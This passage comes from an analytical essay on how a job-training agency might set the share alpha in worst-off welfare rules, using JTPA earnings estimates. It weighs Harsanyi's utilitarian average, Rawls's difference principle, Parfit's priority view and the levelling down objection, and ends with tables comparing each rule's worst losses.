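| 0 | **$16,673** | $15,773 | $16,093 |
| 0.5 | **$12,023** | $11,498 | $11,765 |
| 1 | $6,705 | $6,704 | **$6,840** |
| 1.5 | $3,031 | $3,293 | **$3,315** |
| 2 | $1,616 | **$1,850** | $1,841 |

At ε = 1, the rule for the bottom 30% is the best of the six linear rules. The bottom-quarter rule does better than it only once ε reaches about 1.8. So even a planner who cares a good deal about inequality, but counts everyone's utility, should probably not target the bottom quarter here. The central preference in the Kenyan cash study corresponds to an ε of about 0.7 between its poorer and richer households. That value would favour the mean-maximising rule over the bottom-quarter rule.

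The gap between the two rules at ε = 1 is smaller than the rounding error, since changing the bottom quarter's average by one dollar shifts the total by four times that gap. The $78 gain at the bottom is also probably too high. If the true gain is $20 to $50 smaller and the other bands are unchanged, the bottom-quarter rule beats the mean-maximising one only when ε is above roughly 1.1 to 1.3. If there is no gain at the bottom, the bottom-quarter rule isn't justified at any value of ε.

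Averaging within bands also hides the people who earned nothing, who must have lived on something else, such as benefits, savings or a relative's wages. If every applicant had $5,000 of such support over the 30 months, the bottom band's gain under log utility would shrink to 0.0036 while the other bands would lose 0.0302, and the mean-maximising rule would beat all five worst-off rules. The bottom-quarter rule would need an ε of about 2.6 to beat it. The support wouldn't change which rule is best for the bottom quarter, because adding the same amount to everyone's outcome raises W_α by that amount under every rule. The near-tie under log utility therefore depends heavily on treating earnings as all that people had to live on.

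### Harsanyi's case for the average

Diminishing marginal utility doesn't by itself support W_α. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, defends maximising average utility, not average income. He asks a person to choose between social systems as if she had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. If she maximises her expected utility, she picks the system with the highest average utility. On this view, a job centre should maximise the average of U(y), and the only open question is how quickly U flattens as income rises.

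Harsanyi would estimate U from the risks people are willing to take. Rawls objected that a taste for gambling has no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that such choices reveal how much people care about their goals, since someone who takes a poor bet to pay for university must badly want to go.

W_α fits the same thought experiment if we change the probabilities. At α = 0.25, the person assumes that she will be in the bottom quarter, with an equal chance of each rank within it. As α approaches zero, she assumes that she will be the worst-off person. This is the maximin principle, which judges each option by its worst outcome. Harsanyi thinks it irrational, because someone who followed it could never cross a street in case a car hit her. A share of 0.25 is less extreme, since it only multiplies the probability of each low rank by four, but it still gives the upper three-quarters no chance.

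His best-known example has one dose of an antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. Harsanyi says that under Rawls's principle the dose goes to the cancer patient, as the less fortunate of the two. The choice under W_α can differ. If the outcome is remaining life, whoever misses the dose has almost none, so the two choices tie at α = 0.5 and the healthy patient gets the drug at any larger α.

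Another of his examples does apply here. A surplus can pay either to teach a gifted person advanced mathematics or to give someone with a severe learning disability training that would help only trivially. At α = 0.5, the person with the disability gets the money however small her gain, provided she remains the worse off. At α = 0.75, her gain must be at least half as large as the other person's. Raising the share turns absolute priority into limited priority, at least when there are only two people.

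### What Rawls's principle covers

Harsanyi treats the difference principle as following from the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls the two "very different things" and defends the principle without the rule. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later argument by Rawls that historical advantages and accidents should not affect an agreement on basic principles. That argument concerns fair terms between citizens, so the street-crossing example is not an objection to it.

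But an agency can't justify a worst-off rule simply by citing Rawls, because he restricted the difference principle. Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) describes the principle as applying to the basic structure of society, operating alongside principles of equal liberty and opportunity, and concerning a representative member of the worst-off group instead of individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* adds that Rawls later limited the least advantaged to people who participate fully in society, which may exclude the disabled person in Harsanyi's example.

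Rawls also defines the worst-off group by its expectations, whereas the bottom quarter in the JTPA data includes people with good prospects who earned little over 30 months. Burgh and Melo's version of W_α ranks people by predicted averages, so it is closer to Rawls in this respect than the version based on individual earnings.

When Harsanyi first raised his medical examples, Rawls answered that maximin "is a macro not a micro principle", so it isn't meant to guide how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi called this defence inept, since a health service faces the same choice among hundreds of thousands of patients. He is right that numbers alone can't change the principle. Rawls's restriction makes more sense as a claim about kinds of institution, because a tax system shapes people's whole lives, while a training programme is one small part of a larger system. Either way, the difference principle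 gives a job centre little direct guidance.

It does not supply a value of α either. According to *Who are the least advantaged?*, Rawls suggested counting as least advantaged everyone below half the median income, or everyone below the average for unskilled workers, and conceded that the cutoff is "to a certain extent ad hoc". Among JTPA applicants without offers, half the median would be about $5,000, which implies a share of a little over a third.

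### Parfit's priority view

Parfit separates two reasons for favouring the poor. One is that a given sum of money benefits them more. This is a factual claim about money, and it can fail in particular cases, for instance when a poor person would gain less from a course than a rich person would. The other reason, which he calls the Priority View, is that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is. This is a moral claim, and it holds even in those cases.

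The two reasons can be combined. If the utility of earnings is logarithmic and the planner also gives some priority to the worse off, she should act as if ε were above 1. This is enough to put the bottom-quarter rule ahead of the mean-maximising one in the table above. Parfit doesn't say how much priority to give and thinks we have to use our judgement.

W_α depends on rank, so it is not a version of the Priority View. Parfit compares being badly off to being at a high altitude, where people find it hard to breathe whether or not anyone is lower down. Under W_α, by contrast, a small gain to the third of the four people, who has 10, adds nothing to W_α at α = 0.5. If the second person's outcome then rises from 4 to 12, the third person falls into the bottom half and her gains begin to count, though nothing in her own life has changed. A planner who accepts the Priority View should use a concave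 function of each person's outcome, as Atkinson's formula does.

Parfit also asks whether priority should go to people who are worse off now or over their whole lives. The JTPA outcome covers 30 months, so a worst-off rule based on it treats a temporary loss of income like lasting poverty.

### The sharp cutoff

At α = 0.25, a dollar given to someone just below the cutoff counts four times as much as it would in the population average, while a dollar given to someone just above it counts for nothing. Two applicants whose incomes differ by $10 can fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, which is hard to defend to the one who misses out.

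The value of an extra dollar drops to zero at the cutoff, but W_α changes continuously. If a person's earnings rise from just below the cutoff to far above it, W_α counts only the gain up to the cutoff. A small error in measuring her earnings therefore has only a small effect on W_α, though it can still change who gets a place.

An agency can rely less on a single cutoff by checking its rule at several shares or by averaging W_α over them, as Gini welfare does. A simple version gives weight λ to the bottom quarter's average and 1 − λ to the population's. In the JTPA estimates, the bottom-quarter rule raises the bottom quarter's average by $78 and lowers the population's by $900 compared with the mean-maximising rule, so it does better on the weighted measure only if λ is above 0.92. Among the six linear rules, the mean-maximising rule is best up to a λ of about 0.89, the rule for the bottom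 30% is best from there to 0.98, and the bottom-quarter rule is best above 0.98. Averaging removes the all-or-nothing weights, but the agency must then choose λ instead of α.

### Levelling down

If inequality is bad in itself, a disaster that ruins the rich and helps nobody must be an improvement in at least one respect. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection and finds it forceful, though not decisive. Some egalitarians accept the implication. Parfit quotes Larry Temkin, who thinks a world where everyone is blind is in one respect better than one where only some are, though he would not blind anyone. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that the objection can be resisted. Some people say that levelling down is never better overall, but Parfit (2012) replies that a theory can still be implausible about what makes an outcome better in one respect.

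W_α avoids the objection in both forms. It never rises when someone's outcome falls and nobody else's rises, a property that Burgh and Melo call monotonicity. An inequality index lacks this property. If the fourth person's outcome drops from 20 to 10 and nothing else changes, the Gini index improves from 0.42 to 0.29, while Gini welfare falls from 5.25 to 4.63 and W_α at α = 0.5 stays at 3. An agency that wants to avoid levelling down should therefore maximise a welfare measure rather than minimise an inequality index.

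Staying at 3 is still a weakness, because W_α sets no limit on how much people above the cutoff may lose for each dollar gained below it, and in the JTPA estimates they lose $47. A planner with log utility would take at most $10 from someone with $20,000 to give a dollar to someone with $2,000.

### Setting the share in practice

Fan and colleagues say that α should depend on the problem and on domain knowledge. This works when the outcome has a natural threshold, such as the CD4 count below which serious illness becomes more likely. The agency can then set α to the share of patients below it. No comparable threshold separates the 25th percentile of earnings from the 30th.

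A poverty line leads naturally to a different objective, even though it looks like such a threshold. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty? (2026)* chooses cash transfers within a budget to minimise the expected loss that remains after the transfers. If the loss is the shortfall below the line, the cutoff is fixed and the share of people below it varies. Suppose the line is 5 and the agency can treat one of the four people. Treating the first (2 → 5) cuts the total shortfall from 4 to 1, while treating the second (4 → 8) cuts it only to 3. Half the people start below the line, so converting the line into a share gives α = 0.5, and at that share the worst-off rule treats the second person. An agency that aims to reduce poverty should therefore minimise the shortfall directly instead of converting the line into a share.

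An agency that can't settle on a share could choose the rule whose worst loss, across all the shares it considers plausible, is smallest. For the JTPA rules, the answer depends on how it measures the loss:

| Rule for | Worst loss per person | Worst loss as a share of average earnings | Worst loss as a share of the programme's possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 25% | $900 | 5.5% | 63% |
| Bottom 30% | $580 | **3.5%** | 41% |
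| Bottom 40% | $441 | 5.6% | 31% |
| Bottom 50% | $407 | 6.7% | **28%** |
| Bottom 80% | $269 | 11.9% | 42% |
| Everyone | **$78** | 14.6% | 51% |

The method selects the mean-maximising rule if the measure is in dollars, the rule for the bottom 30% if it is in percentages, and the rule for the bottom half if it is relative to what the programme can achieve. Choosing the unit amounts to deciding how much a poor person's dollar counts, so the method requires a value judgement even though it appears to avoid one. Every rule except those for the bottom quarter and the bottom 80% comes first or a close second on at least one of the three measures.

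Publishing the whole loss table, as Fan and colleagues do, leaves that judgement to the people accountable for it. The table should give the losses in dollars as well as percentages, with standard errors for the differences between rules, so that a minister can see what each choice gives up.

Breaking ties by the population average is useful whatever share the agency picks. The agency can also do this for near-ties, by finding every rule whose W_α is within some tolerance of the best and choosing the one with the highest population average. With the JTPA estimates and a target of the bottom quarter, a tolerance of $10 selects the rule for the bottom 30%. A tolerance of $47, the standard error of the bottom-quarter estimate, selects the rule for the bottom half, which costs the population $407 per person instead of $900.
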